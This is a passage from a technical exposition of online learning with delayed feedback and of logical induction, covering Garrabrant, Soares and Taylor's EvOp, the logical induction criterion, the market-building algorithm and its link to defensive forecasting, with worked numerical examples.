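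If the delay is fixed, the forecaster can run several copies of the mixture and use them in turn. Joulani, György and Szepesvári turned this simple remedy into a general method in 2013. If every answer arrives nine rounds late, for example, the forecaster runs ten copies, one of which handles rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on. Each copy has the answer to its last question before it predicts again, and its regret is at most ln N. With ten experts, the limit on total regret rises from 2.3 to 23 for the mixture, and from 34 to 107 for Hedge over 1,000 rounds.

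Newer methods avoid separate copies and handle delays that vary. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) covers problems where the forecaster chooses numbers, such as a set of weights, and the loss is a convex function of them. Regret grows roughly as √(T + D), where D is the sum of all the delays over T rounds. For losses with more curvature, such as squared error, regret is at most roughly s × ln T, where s is the largest number of answers outstanding at any time. The 2026 algorithm adapts to the type of loss, which had to be specified in advance for earlier algorithms. For each unanswered question, it sets aside part of the weights it used for the prediction, so that it can later apply the answer to those weights rather than to their replacements.

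The delays can even grow without limit, as long as they grow slowly enough. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) shows how a single learner can adjust its learning rate in this case, since it can record how late each answer was. If the answer to question t arrives √t rounds late, then after 1,000 rounds D is about 21,000 and √(T + D) is about 149, or 0.15 per round. After a million rounds, √(T + D) is about 0.026 per round.

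But suppose the answer to question t is delayed by t rounds, so that the answer to question 500 arrives in round 1,000. We count each delay only up to round T, because waiting beyond the last round doesn't affect any prediction. Even so, D is about T²/4, and √(T + D) is about T/2. This grows in proportion to T, so the bound no longer implies that regret per round shrinks. Proportional delays are short for questions about calculations. If question n takes 2ⁿ steps to settle and the forecaster can do a thousand steps a day, then after a thousand days it has settled fewer than 20 questions.

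### Why average regret can fail to vanish

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) shows that this is a real obstacle and not a weakness of the proofs. The paper's goal is to use the results of small calculations to predict the results of calculations that are too large to run. For example, someone might run a physics simulator on many small environments and then predict where a ball will end up in a large one. In the paper's model, each observation reveals the answers to finitely many questions, in any order and after any delay, and some answers may never arrive. Forecasters may abstain. The outcomes are random, so there is a correct probability to aim for. A forecaster is optimal on the questions it answers if it always minimises the expected loss given the observations so far, and if the answers to those questions all eventually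 arrive.

Their counterexample uses fair coins. Forecasters predict the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, and they learn how each coin landed only after making all their predictions about it. The loss is squared error. The optimal forecaster always gives heads a probability of one half and loses 0.25 on each prediction. A gambler always gives heads a probability of 1, losing nothing if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails.

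After four coins, there have been 1,111 predictions, and the optimal forecaster has a total loss of 278. If the fourth coin landed heads, the gambler lost nothing on the last 1,000 predictions and at most 111 on the others, so the optimal forecaster's regret is at least 167. If it landed tails, the optimal forecaster's regret to an opposite gambler, who always predicts tails, is also at least 167. Each new coin accounts for at least nine tenths of all the predictions so far, so after every coin the optimal forecaster's regret to one of the gamblers is at least 15% of the number of predictions. To avoid large regret, a forecaster would have to lean toward the correct outcome on every coin, which nobody can do. So if both gamblers are among the experts, no forecaster's average regret tends to zero.

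Low regret is therefore both unattainable here and the wrong goal. After the fourth coin lands heads, a forecaster that weights experts by total loss may put nearly all its weight on the first gambler. It then assigns heads a probability near 1 in all 10,000 predictions about the fifth coin. If that coin lands tails, the forecaster's loss on these predictions is nearly 10,000, whereas answering one half each time would have given a loss of 2,500.

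Discounting later predictions so that every coin counts about equally works for this example, but it fails if the kth coin appears 10 to the power of 10ᵏ times. Garrabrant and his co-authors object that choosing a new discount for each environment amounts to building in the right forecaster from the start.

### Scoring a sparse set of predictions

The gamblers owe their success to making a large number of predictions about the same coin before the answer arrives. To stop this, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor propose an algorithm called EvOp, which compares forecasters on only some of their predictions. For each pair of forecasters, it does the following:

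1. Find the next question on which both make a prediction and the predictions differ by more than a chosen threshold.
2. Wait until the answer to that question arrives, ignoring all other predictions in the meantime.
3. Add the difference between the two losses to a running total, with a small allowance in favour of the forecaster under test, and return to step 1.

EvOp repeats this for finer and finer thresholds. It then finds each forecaster's worst comparison with any other and copies the forecaster whose worst comparison is best. The list of forecasters may be infinite, so handicaps favour those near the top and discount comparisons with those further down. With these handicaps, EvOp has to check only finitely many comparisons each time.

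In the coin example, each coin now counts once. Over 20 coins, the optimal forecaster loses 5 in total, and the gambler who predicts heads does better only if at least 16 coins land heads, which has a probability of about 0.6%. The gambler's chance of being ahead shrinks further as more coins are tossed.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if some forecaster on the list is optimal on a subsequence of questions, then with probability 1 EvOp's predictions on that subsequence converge to that forecaster's. An optimal forecaster can fall behind a rival by chance, but the probability that it ever falls behind by a given amount decreases exponentially with the amount, so its worst comparison stays bounded. EvOp eventually stops copying any forecaster whose predictions keep differing from the optimal one's by at least a fixed amount, because that forecaster falls further and further behind.

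This convergence may take a very long time. The example with 20 coins requires about 11 billion billion predictions. In general, the delays compound because each comparison has to wait for the previous answer. If the answer to question n arrives on day 2n, the comparisons start on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a hundred of them take about 10³⁰ days. If it arrives on day 2ⁿ, they start on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the next one starts on a day whose number has nearly 20,000 digits. Garrabrant and his co-authors remark that calling their bounds weak is an understatement. The later regret bounds for delayed answers don't solve the problem, since the coin example applies to every forecaster.

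The theorem also requires an optimal forecaster on EvOp's list. If the best available forecaster gives 12% to events whose true probability is 10%, the theorem does not ensure that EvOp will learn to copy it. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor left open how to match the best forecaster when none is optimal.

The theorem also does not cover actual calculations, because it assumes random outcomes and the result of a calculation is fixed. The three researchers expected it to extend to fixed sequences that look random to every forecaster with limited computing power, such as all polynomial-time forecasters. If a rival kept beating a forecaster that was optimal on such a sequence, the rival would have found a pattern, so the sequence would not look random. But in 2016 the researchers knew of no satisfactory definition of looking random in this sense, so the argument remained informal.

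Finally, EvOp learns from the outcomes of separate questions, so its guarantee does not require the probabilities of a claim and its negation to add up to 1 before the answer is known.

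## The logical induction criterion

EvOp can score a forecaster only after the answer to a question is known. But if a forecaster gives both a claim and its negation a probability of 0.6, a bettor can profit immediately with a Dutch book, like the one on rain. Logical induction builds on this kind of bet. It replaces experts that make predictions with traders, which receive the combined probabilities and profit from flaws in them. A trader can profit without predicting whether a claim is true.

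### Shares, prices and worlds

A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A market is a program that gives every sentence a price each day, a rational number between 0 and 1. If the price of a sentence A is 0.75 on day 5, traders can buy or sell any number of shares in A for 75 cents each that day. The price is also the reasoner's probability for A.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare a market to a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. The reasoner fills in one column a day, which separates what it believes now from what it could work out later. Most people know at once that 1 + 1 is even, but someone who sees a long sum of ones has to count them first. Until then, the cell for the sentence "this sum is even" might hold a probability of 0.5.

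The sentences can be about numbers or about what a program will do. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of the claim that an opponent in a game will cooperate. Some programs cooperate only if they can prove such a claim within a fixed budget, so for them the claim is either proved or not. A market would also give it a price while the search for a proof continues.

The deductive process is a program that reveals a finite set of sentences by each day n, and the set never shrinks. For example, it might reveal all theorems of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

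A world assigns true or false to every sentence. To remain possible on day n, it only has to make all the revealed sentences true and follow the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". Any sentence that begins "for every x" counts as a single unit, and so does "1 + 1 = 2", just as "h entails e" did for Garber, so a world where 1 + 1 = 2 is false remains possible until the deductive process rules it out. Requiring full logical consistency from the start would bring back logical omniscience. Checking the weaker requirement on any finite list of sentences takes only a truth table.

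### What traders may do

Each day, a trader submits a finite list of orders. Each order specifies a sentence and a formula for how many shares to buy, based on the prices up to and including that day's. A negative number means selling. For example, a trader might buy P(not not A) − P(A) shares in A and sell the same number in "not not A". If A costs 40 cents and "not not A" costs 50, the trader buys a tenth of a share in A for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share in "not not A" for 5, gaining a cent. If the prices are swapped, the same formula reverses the trade.

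The formulas must be continuous, so a tiny change in prices can make only a tiny change in an order. To see why, let χ be the sentence "today's price of χ is below 50 cents". Arithmetic can express this because a market is a program and sentences have code numbers. Consider a trader that buys one share of χ if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. If the price is 49 cents, χ is true and the trader gains 51 cents. If the price is 50 cents, χ is false and the trader gains 50 cents. The trader profits at any price, and it can repeat this with a new sentence every day. A continuous trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between, so the market can prevent the profit by setting that price.

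Traders must also produce each day's list of orders in polynomial time. Without a time limit, a trader could run the market's own program, find today's price of χ in advance, and submit a fixed order to buy or sell one share. A fixed order is continuous, so the first condition would allow it. If the trader waited for each answer before betting on the next such sentence, it would never have more than $1 at risk and would gain at least 50 cents each time. No market could withstand every trader of this kind. With the time limit, the market's program can be slower than any single trader, and Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that some market withstands them all. A stricter limit, such as n² steps, would allow a faster market, but that market would miss more patterns.

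### Exploitation

A trader's value in a world is its cash plus $1 for each share it holds in a true sentence, minus $1 for each such share it has sold. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, the deductive process reveals this sentence on day 10, and a trader buys one share a day. On day 9, the trader's value is $4.50 in the worlds where the sentence is true and −$4.50 in those where it is false. On day 10, only the worlds where it is true remain, so the trader's value is $5 in all of them, and it rises by 50 cents a day after that.

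A trader exploits the market if its values, taken over every day n and every world still possible on day n, have a lower bound but no upper bound. In the example, the lower bound is −$4.50. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

The lower bound excludes traders that win by risking unlimited losses. A trader that doubles its stake after every loss recovers everything with its first win, but it loses 1,023 times its first stake after ten losses in a row, and more after a longer run.

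A trader can profit from shares in sentences that the deductive process never settles. In an example from the 2016 paper, a trader buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents and ten of another at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If the process later proves that at least one of the two is true, the shares are worth at least $10, even if no proof ever shows which one.

Some pricing errors guarantee a trader a profit before the deductive process has revealed anything. Suppose the market prices A at 0.50 and "A or B" at 0.45. A trader who sells one share of A and buys one share of "A or B" is left with 5 cents.

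| World | Owed on A | Received on "A or B" | Trader's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | $1 | $1 | $0.05 |
| A is false, B is true | $0 | $1 | $1.05 |
| Both are false | $0 | $0 | $0.05 |

The trader can never owe money on the pair, because "A or B" pays out whenever A does. If the error persists and the trader repeats the trade every day, the trader's holdings after n days are worth at least 0.05 × n dollars in every world. This minimum is $50 after 1,000 days and grows without limit.

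The trader becomes continuous if it trades 20 × (P(A) − P(A or B)) pairs when this number is positive and none otherwise. It trades one pair when the gap is 5 cents, half a pair when the gap is 2.5 cents, and no pairs when there is no gap. If the market corrects the error on day 21, the trader stops trading with a value between $1 and $21, so it has not exploited the market.

The market can still be exploited if it prices A and "A or B" equally. Suppose both prices are 0.50 every day, and a second trader sells a share of A and buys a share of "A or B" each day, at no net cost. This trader can never owe money, and after n days it is n dollars ahead in any world where A is false and B is true. If the deductive process never rules out such worlds, the trader exploits the market. To avoid this, the market must eventually price "A or B" above A.

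### Comparison with the Dutch book condition

The Dutch book condition allows equal prices for A and "A or B", because posting them doesn't guarantee a loss. The logical induction criterion is stricter in this respect but more lenient in most others.

| | Dutch book condition | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Bets | Any finite set, at one set of prices | A finite set each day, forever, in amounts that vary continuously with the prices |
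| Bettor | A bookie who may know any logical fact | A program that produces its orders in polynomial time |
| Settlement | Once, in every logically possible world | A new valuation each day, in every world that remains |
| Failure | Any sure loss | Possible losses without limit, to a trader whose own possible losses are bounded |

Garrabrant and colleagues credit Hacking and Eells with calling for a weaker Dutch book condition. Hacking's version requires an account of what the bettor knows. A logical inductor uses the list of revealed sentences instead.

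### Adding observations

The definition of a deductive process does not restrict where the sentences come from, so the process can also reveal observations. The 2016 paper suggests reserving some basic sentences for the bits of a webcam image and others for mathematics. A single market would then price both kinds of sentence.

This matters for mixed questions like the one about the bridge. Suppose the market prices "the steel is weak" at 0.20, "if the steel is weak, the bridge will fail" at 0.90, and "the bridge will fail" at 0.04. A test of the steel settles the first sentence and a calculation settles the second. A trader can sell one share of each of the first two sentences and buy one share of the third, which leaves it with $1.06. If the first two sentences are both true, the bridge will fail, so the trader owes $2 and collects $1. Otherwise it owes at most $1. The trader therefore gains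 at least 6 cents in every case. If the first two prices stay the same, the market must price failure at 0.10 or more to remove this opportunity.

Garrabrant and his co-authors leave the webcam idea to future work. Their proof that logical inductors exist assumes that a program could generate everything the deductive process reveals. A program can generate theorems but not random coin tosses, and nobody knows whether one could generate a camera feed. They remark in a footnote that one could build a logical inductor that receives a random bit each day, but they don't build one.

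"Logical Induction" proves two results that bear on observations. The first is about conditional prices, which divide the price of "A and B" by the price of B. If B becomes a new assumption, these conditional prices again form a logical inductor. The same is true for an endless list of assumptions if a program can generate them in polynomial time, which is generally not guaranteed for a camera feed.

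The second result compares logical inductors with Solomonoff's mixture M on an endless series of yes-or-no sentences that the axioms don't constrain, such as the readings of an instrument. In the limit, the market's probability for any finite string of readings is at least C times M's, where C is a positive constant. By the argument used for mixtures, the total logarithmic loss of the limiting probabilities therefore exceeds M's by at most ln(1/C), which would be about 6.9 if C were 1/1,000. This bound applies only to the prices that the market approaches after unlimited time, so it doesn't limit the error of today's price for tomorrow's reading.

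*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which proposes a competing framework, doubts that logical induction extends readily beyond formal logic. It objects that the method's empirical induction ignores the structure of quantified sentences. This could matter for general laws. Suppose the process reveals that swan 1 is white, then swan 2, and so on forever. Worlds where all these sentences are true but "every swan is white" is false always remain possible, because the method treats the law as a separate unit. If the law's price approached 1, a trader could buy its negation ever more cheaply, with limited total spending and unlimited possible gains. The price must therefore settle below 1, however many white swans the process reveals. Demski's random theories had the same problem.

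### Is it irrational to be exploitable?

The main argument for the criterion is that a market can satisfy it only by learning. If a fast program can detect a pattern that the prices never reflect, some trader can profit from that pattern. Earlier writers wanted twelve properties. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their method for only two of them, computability and resistance to Dutch books, and they prove that the other ten follow. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is. They concede that people could disagree about how well the method achieves some of these properties, since a few hold only in the limit or with errors that shrink slowly.

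Critics of betting arguments reply that the goal of belief is truth, whereas losing money is a practical problem. They add that nobody has to post prices on every sentence and accept all bets, and that a person offered a strange pair of bets on A and "A or B" can decline.

But the error exists even if nobody bets. Suppose the market moves both prices, 0.50 and 0.45, to 0.475. The new prices are more accurate in every case. The total squared error falls from 0.5525 to 0.5513 if A is true, from 0.5525 to 0.5013 if only B is true, and from 0.4525 to 0.4513 if neither is true. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce based a general argument for coherence on accuracy instead of betting.

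Steady trading profits also show that prices are inaccurate. Suppose a trader buys or sells at most one share a day and actually gains an average of c dollars a day. Raising each price when the trader buys and lowering it when the trader sells, by c times the size of the order, would reduce the average squared error by at least c². For example, if the trader gains an average of 10 cents a day, the error would fall by at least 0.01.

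This defence covers only gains that occur, whereas exploitation also includes gains that are only possible. Suppose a market always prices "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" at 0. Nearly all mathematicians believe this sentence is false, and if they are right, the price is perfectly accurate. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent Peano arithmetic cannot refute the sentence, so some worlds where it is true are never ruled out. A trader that takes one free share a day risks nothing and has unlimited possible gains, so it exploits the market even if the price is accurate.

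A defender can answer that nothing the deductive process has revealed justifies this certainty. Anyone who trusts the axioms can add a statement of their consistency to the revealed sentences, and the criterion then allows a probability of 0, though the same question arises again for the enlarged set of axioms. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the criterion a norm for reasoning from what one has accepted, with no guidance on what to accept.

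The final prices of a logical inductor also fail the criterion, though it is harder to explain why. These prices are coherent and give probability 1 to every theorem, yet a trader could exploit a reasoner that posted them from the first day. Twenty independent sentences that the axioms leave open can be true or false in over a million combinations, so at least one combination costs less than a millionth of a dollar. Because the prices never move, the trader has time to find that combination and can buy over 500,000 shares in it for 50 cents. It can then spend 25 cents on a still cheaper combination of more sentences, then 12.5 cents, and so on, so it never risks more than a dollar but its possible gains have no limit. The reasoner is exploitable because, unlike a logical inductor, it doesn't change its prices in response to traders' orders. It is hard to see what it has got wrong about mathematics.

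The criterion can also seem too demanding. The nth binary digit of √2 takes only polynomial time to compute, so a trader can exploit a market that prices "the nth digit is 1" at one half forever. Yet one half is a sensible probability for a person without a computer. One can reply that the framework permits a weaker class of traders for a weaker reasoner.

The criterion rules out nothing for someone who will make forecasts for only 1,000 days. Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices arbitrarily on finitely many days, for example by setting every price to 0 on day 23. We can still compare how much a particular trader has won so far with the most it could have lost. If a trader has made a risk-free $50 by trading shares in A and "A or B", that is a bad sign about the prices whatever happens after day 1,000. But we must choose the traders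 in advance, because in hindsight we can always write one that bought the right shares.

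## Building a logical inductor

To prove that logical inductors exist, Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces one for any deductive process that a program can run. On day n, the algorithm works with the first n traders on a list that eventually includes every efficient trader. It limits what each trader can lose, adds their orders together, and searches for prices at which the combined orders can gain almost nothing. It uses those prices as the day's probabilities.

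This is possible because traders submit formulas instead of fixed orders, so the algorithm can calculate how much each trader would buy at any price before it sets one.

### Listing the traders

No program can determine in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists the efficient traders by pairing programs with polynomial time limits. If the limit is n² + 5, the algorithm runs the program for at most 105 steps on day 10. If the program prints a valid list of orders in that time, those are the trader's orders for the day. Otherwise the trader does nothing. Every pair therefore behaves as an efficient trader, and the list includes all efficient traders. The kth trader on the list starts trading on day k.

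### Budgeter

If the algorithm added up the traders' orders, one trader's losses could cancel another's gains. For example, if one trader makes a dollar a day and another loses a dollar a day, their combined orders make nothing, even though the first trader is exploiting the market. A subroutine called Budgeter prevents this by giving each trader a budget.

Suppose the budget is $5, the trader's past trades are worth −$2 in some world that is still possible, and today's orders could lose another $4 in that world. Only $3 of the budget is left, so Budgeter multiplies all of today's orders by 3/4. It does the same calculation for every remaining world and uses the smallest multiplier. The possible loss depends on today's prices, so the multiplier is also a continuous formula in those prices.

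Without the cut, the trader would have fallen to −$6. Budgeter tracks this uncut total, and once it reaches the limit, this copy of the trader never trades again. Another copy with a budget of $7 keeps trading as before.

The algorithm runs copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, because there is no way to tell in advance how much a successful trader will need to risk. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses by definition, so any copy with a large enough budget trades exactly as the original does.

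### TradingFirm

The next subroutine, TradingFirm, multiplies the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds up the results to form one combined trader. The first trader's $1 copy has a weight of 1/4, and the third trader's $2 copy has a weight of 1/32. The weights add up to 1. A copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars, so the combined trader can lose at most the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is $2.

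The sum covers infinitely many budgets, but the algorithm can compute it in finitely many steps. Only n traders are active on day n, and the algorithm can calculate a limit on what they could have lost by then. Copies of a trader with budgets above that limit all place the same orders, so the algorithm can combine them into one term.

### MarketMaker with one sentence

The last subroutine, MarketMaker, sets the prices. Suppose there is only one sentence, with price p, and two traders. The first orders 2(0.7 − p) shares and the second orders 0.4 − p, with any weights already included. Their total order is

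2(0.7 − p) + (0.4 − p) = 1.8 − 3p,

which is zero at p = 0.6. At that price, the first trader buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2.

| Price | Total order | Combined gain if true | Combined gain if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | buy 0.3 | $0.15 | −$0.15 |
| 0.6 | none | $0 | $0 |
| 0.7 | sell 0.3 | −$0.09 | $0.21 |

At 60 cents, the traders are in effect betting against each other. If the sentence is true, the first gains 8 cents and the second loses 8. If it is false, the first loses 12 cents and the second gains 12. At any other price, the traders together could profit at the market's expense.

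Some total orders don't reach zero at any possible price. If the total order is 1.5 − p, for example, the traders would buy at every price from 0 to 1. MarketMaker then sets the price to 1, and the traders pay 50 cents for half a share, which can never be worth more than that. If the traders would sell at every price, MarketMaker sets the price to 0, and they receive nothing for shares on which they may have to pay out. A price of 1 may therefore mean only that the traders active so far would buy at every price, not that anyone has proved the sentence.

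With one sentence, these cases cover everything, because a continuous order can't switch from buying to selling without passing through zero.

### Many sentences at once

When there are several sentences, the order for one may depend on the price of another. Let the prices of sentences A and B be a and b, and suppose the traders order 0.3 + b/2 − a shares in A and 0.9 − a − b shares in B. If b is 0.6, setting a to 0.6 brings the order for A to zero, but the traders then want to sell 0.3 shares in B. Lowering b to 0.3 brings the order for B to zero, but then they want to sell A. Both orders are zero only at a = 0.5 and b = 0.4.

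To show that suitable prices always exist, Garrabrant and his co-authors define a rule for adjusting them. The rule adds each sentence's order to its price, then changes any result above 1 to 1 and any result below 0 to 0. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a continuous rule that turns every list of m numbers between 0 and 1 into a list of the same kind leaves at least one list unchanged. The framework requires the traders' formulas to be continuous so that the adjustment rule is continuous too.

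If the rule leaves a list of prices unchanged, any sentence the traders are buying must already be priced at $1 and any sentence they are selling at $0, since otherwise the rule would raise the first price or lower the second. The traders therefore can't profit in any world.

The theorem guarantees that such prices exist but doesn't give a way to find them. Applying the rule repeatedly may not find them. In the example with one sentence, the rule changes a price p to 1.8 − 2p, with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1. Starting from 0.7, the price moves to 0.4, then to 1, then to 0, and then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The rule leaves a price of 0.6 unchanged, but no other starting price leads to 0.6.

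The right price may also be irrational, but the market can only output rational prices. For example, if the traders' total order at price p is 1 − 2p² shares, it is zero at p = 1/√2, or about 0.7071. MarketMaker therefore accepts prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. On day 10 this limit is about $0.00098. A price of 0.7 fails because the traders would buy 0.02 shares and gain $0.006 if the sentence is true, but a price of 0.707 passes because they could gain only about $0.00009.

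MarketMaker finds acceptable prices by going through the possible lists of fractions until one passes. It tests each list by calculating the combined trader's gain under every assignment of true and false to the traded sentences. The search always ends because, by continuity, any fractions close enough to the exact solution will pass. Untraded sentences get a price of 0, so on any given day all but finitely many sentences, including many theorems, have a price of 0.

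### How proofs affect the prices

MarketMaker does not use the deductive process's output. It even allows for worlds where A is true and "A or B" is false. Only Budgeter uses that output and the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", and it affects prices by controlling which traders can keep trading.

Suppose the deductive process proves a sentence priced at 80 cents. A trader that keeps selling it at that price loses 20 cents a share in every remaining world, so its copies run out of budget one after another. A trader that buys it cannot lose money, so Budgeter never cuts its orders. Budgeter also never cuts the orders of a trader that sells A and buys "A or B" whenever A is priced higher, because that trader cannot lose money either. As the traders on the losing side drop out, the remaining orders balance only at a higher price for the theorem, or a smaller gap between A and "A or B".

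### Why no trader exploits the result

MarketMaker limits the combined trader's gain to $1/2 on day 1, $1/4 on day 2, $1/8 on day 3 and so on. Its total gain therefore never reaches $1 in any world.

Now suppose that trader k exploits the market. It misses the first k − 1 days, but this changes its value by no more than a fixed amount. Its losses are bounded, so for some budget b the copy with that budget is never cut, and this copy's gains grow without limit. TradingFirm includes the copy with weight 2^(−k−b), and all the other copies together can lose at most $2. So

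combined trader's value ≥ 2^(−k−b) × copy's value − 2.

If the copy's value has no upper limit, neither does the combined trader's. But the combined trader's value is always below $1, so trader k can't exploit the market. Every efficient trader is on the list, so the market is a logical inductor.

The proof also shows that the copy of the kth trader with a budget of $b can win at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. With a budget of $5, that limit is $98,304 for the tenth trader and about 10³² dollars for the hundredth. The proof therefore rules out unlimited winnings but allows very large ones, though the actual winnings may be far smaller.

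### Defensive forecasting

The argument for a single price predates logical induction and appears in *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005). In that paper, a player called Skeptic bets against a forecaster's probabilities, and a third player, Reality, decides the outcomes. Skeptic multiplying his starting money many times over would be evidence against the forecasts. Before each forecast, Skeptic must announce how much he would bet at every possible probability, and this amount must vary continuously with the probability. The forecaster then chooses a probability at which Skeptic bets nothing. If there is none, the forecaster chooses 1 if Skeptic always wants to buy and 0 if he always wants to sell. Skeptic's money therefore never grows, whatever Reality does.

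*Predictions as statements and decisions* traces this result to a 2004 lemma by Akimichi Takemura and, before that, to Leonid Levin's work on tests of randomness. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, 2005) extends the result to a wider class of games, including those with more than two possible outcomes. The method is still in use, and the survey *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) describes it as a way to make predictions by correcting past mistakes.

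The quality of the forecasts depends on the test Skeptic applies. Suppose he checks only whether the total number of events matches the sum of the forecasts, and bets an amount that doesn't depend on the price. The forecaster then predicts 1 whenever more events have occurred than the sum of the forecasts, and 0 whenever fewer have. The total error never exceeds 1, but the forecasts are useless because each gives its event a probability of 0 or 1.

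Vovk and colleagues therefore have Skeptic check calibration at each level of probability. In their algorithm, K29, Skeptic's bet at p is a sum of past errors in which forecasts close to p count most. If events given a probability of about 0.3 have occurred too often, Skeptic tends to buy at prices near 0.3, and the forecaster has to choose a different price. Finding it is easy because there is only one price to set. The program starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and repeatedly keeps the half in which the bet changes sign, so ten steps narrow the price to within about a thousandth.

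On 1,000 random bits, K29's forecasts nearly matched those of Laplace's rule, which follows the share of ones so far. The researchers then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. K29 lowered its forecasts fairly quickly when the zeros began. When the ones began, its forecasts rose again but paused around 0.5, the frequency of ones in the first 1,000 bits.

A logical inductor must do three things that this game does not require. First, it must value shares in every remaining world, because a trader may hold shares in a sentence for years or forever, whereas Skeptic's bets settle after every round. Second, it must price many sentences whose truth values are connected. Third, it must withstand every test that an efficient trader can carry out, whereas Vovk and his co-authors choose the tests and can combine several into one. The construction uses budgets and weights to combine infinitely many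 such tests safely.

### Running time

These additions make the algorithm extremely slow. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical" and say they chose their definitions for clarity instead of speed. They give no formula for the running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions.

The order of the list matters a great deal. Suppose the second pair is a program that never stops and the polynomial n¹⁰⁰. On day 2, the algorithm must run this program for 2¹⁰⁰ steps before stopping it, which would take trillions of years. A different list could put this pair later, but every list must include it.

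The search for prices is also slow. For ten sentences priced in whole cents, there are about 10²⁰ possible lists of prices, and each requires checking 1,024 assignments of true and false. The limit on gains halves every day, so the prices generally have to be set in finer fractions over time.

The algorithm also can't save time by ignoring traders with tiny weights. If a trader's gains grow without limit, so does a billionth of those gains, so a trader that the algorithm stopped running might exploit the market. Garrabrant and his co-authors add that the algorithm doesn't decide which questions are worth thinking about. They leave open how a logical inductor's running time trades off against how fast its prices settle, though they prove that no program can compute in advance how long each theorem's price will take to approach 1.

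Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python*, written to accompany a guide for software engineers, is a working implementation of a reduced version of the algorithm that favors simplicity over efficiency. It includes the price search, the budgets and the weighted sum, but it does not generate a list of all traders, so the user supplies one trader with each new observation. Given a trader that buys one sentence when its price is below 4/5 and sells it when the price is above 4/5, the code finds the price of 4/5.

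The package's example has two updates. After the first, "the sky is blue" has a price of 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" has a price of 0. This is the largest possible error of its kind, and the trader that sells A and buys "A or B" would profit from it at once. The second update swaps the two prices. The prices only have to hold up against the traders that the user has supplied, and none of these could correct the error. So the code shows that the steps work together on a few sentences, but it cannot show what probability a full logical inductor would assign to an open conjecture in mathematics.

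### How the order of traders shapes early prices

In the full algorithm, the order in which traders are listed strongly affects early prices. Suppose the list starts with the two traders from the example, with their orders taken before weighting, and that none of their copies has run out of budget. The copies of the first trader on the list have a total weight of 1/2, and those of the second have a total weight of 1/4. If the trader that orders 2(0.7 − p) comes first, the price is 0.64. If the other comes first, the price of the same sentence is 0.55. Both lists lead to a logical inductor.

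Short programs could come first, much as Solomonoff's mixture gives them more weight, but the proof doesn't require it. The chosen order acts like a prior over which patterns deserve attention. It can affect the price of a sentence for a long time, and if the axioms neither prove nor disprove the sentence, the effect may never disappear.

Budgets also affect prices, and they can reduce the influence of a trader that is right. For example, the trader that buys a 50-cent share of "1 + 1 = 2" every day before the proof arrives on day 10 could lose $4.50 by day 9. Its copies with budgets of $1 to $4 have stopped trading by then, and they never resume, even after the proof. The remaining copies have only a sixteenth of the trader's original weight.

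### Is a trader's wealth a degree of truth?

A 2026 debate was about whether the money a trader has made can measure how true its picture of the world is. The argument in favor is that traders resemble scientific theories. A trader can bet on only one subject, and several traders can be right at the same time, whereas the hypotheses in a Bayesian mixture compete to be the one true description. A trader also makes money by predicting what others did not expect, which is how a theory earns respect.

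Even the proposal's supporters saw a difficulty in that traders compete for wealth, while similar theories can all be close to the truth. If a trader with a nearly correct theory split its money equally among ten slight variants, each variant would be about as true as the original but have a tenth of the wealth. Profit also depends on disagreeing with the market, so a trader that agrees with every price has no reason to trade and stays poor, however accurate it is.

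A critic objected that the algorithm assigns the starting budgets arbitrarily and never rules out a trader for being poor. The construction supports this objection. Unlike Hedge, which shifts weight towards experts that do well, TradingFirm never increases a trader's weight. Winning only lets a trader place larger orders before it reaches its budget. And the trader that sells A and buys "A or B" can make a lot of money without predicting whether A is true.

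So a trader's wealth is evidence that it has found errors in the prices, which is different from having a true theory. Its wealth also depends on when it started trading. A trader that started in 1915 with Einstein's theory of gravitation would have made nothing from the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, because the market would already have priced that fact near 1. To profit, the trader would have had to wait for a prediction that nobody had yet checked.

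## What logical inductors learn, and how fast

The order in which the algorithm lists traders affects early prices, but many theorems hold for any order because they follow from the logical induction criterion alone. Most of the proofs assume that the prices lack some property and describe an efficient trader that would profit from this forever, so the market cannot be a logical inductor. The theorems assume a consistent set of axioms, such as those of Peano arithmetic, and a deductive process that eventually rules out exactly the worlds that contradict them. Pₙ(φ) is the price of the sentence φ on day n.

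### Prices settle down

The price of every sentence converges to a limit, P∞(φ). To see why, suppose the price of φ falls below 40 cents and rises above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader can buy a share below 40 cents, wait until the price passes 60, sell the share and start again. Each cycle earns at least 20 cents, and the trader never has more than 40 cents at risk, so it exploits the market.

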